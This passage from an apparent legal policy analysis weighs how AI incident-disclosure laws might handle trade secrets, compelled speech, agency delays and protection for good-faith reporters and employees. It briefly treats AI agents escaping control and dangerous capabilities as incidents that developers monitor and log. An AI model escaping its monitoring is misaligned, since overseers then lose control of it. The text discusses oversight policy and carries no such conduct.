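| Secrets leak | Mostly met for trade secrets, less so for classified work | Met while the delay lasts | Not met |
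| Minor notices hide serious ones | Met only if the public list is narrow | Not met | Not met |
| Compelled speech | Partly met if the notice is factual | Not met | Not met |

A short notice would do the most to limit the harm from disclosure, because it would leave out the details, which contain most of the dangerous or valuable information. Congress would have to decide who writes it. If Commerce wrote the notice from the company's confidential report, the company would not have to publish anything, which would weaken the compelled-speech objection. The *Sanchez* court looked favorably on a similar alternative when it suggested that California could estimate supply-chain emissions itself. The objection would not disappear, because the company would still have to report to the government.

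If the government wrote the notices, an agency that prefers silence could again hold them back. The law could address this by giving Commerce a fixed deadline and letting the company publish its own notice if the department missed it. An inspector general could compare the confidential reports with the published notices every few months, since a journalist could not enforce a deadline for an incident that nobody had heard of.

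An official's power to delay publication is most useful for incidents for which a short notice works badly, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. The official should not work for an agency with a stake in the incident. If the Secretary of Defense could postpone news about a model the Pentagon used, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was military necessity or embarrassment. The SEC's rule reduces this problem by giving the decision to the Attorney General and limiting extensions. An AI law could also require the eventual notice to state how long the delay lasted and who approved it.

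Protection for good-faith reporters is the only one of the three that directly addresses companies' reluctance to look for problems. It should protect reporters from liability for honest mistakes in a report and from the report's use against them in court, but not from liability for the harm itself. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. H.R. 9477 takes roughly this approach to evidence but gives no immunity for honest mistakes.

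The protection should also cover employees, who often know about an incident before their company admits it. Croxton and colleagues suggested borrowing from California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred employers from preventing or punishing reports to the government.

A careful company's reputation could still suffer when a less careful rival finds fewer incidents. But a law could give legal protection only to developers that monitored their agents and kept the logs. The developer that found twelve escapes would then have a protection in court that its rival lacked. Companies could also state in each notice how much monitoring they did, so that readers would not mistake a lack of monitoring for a good safety record.
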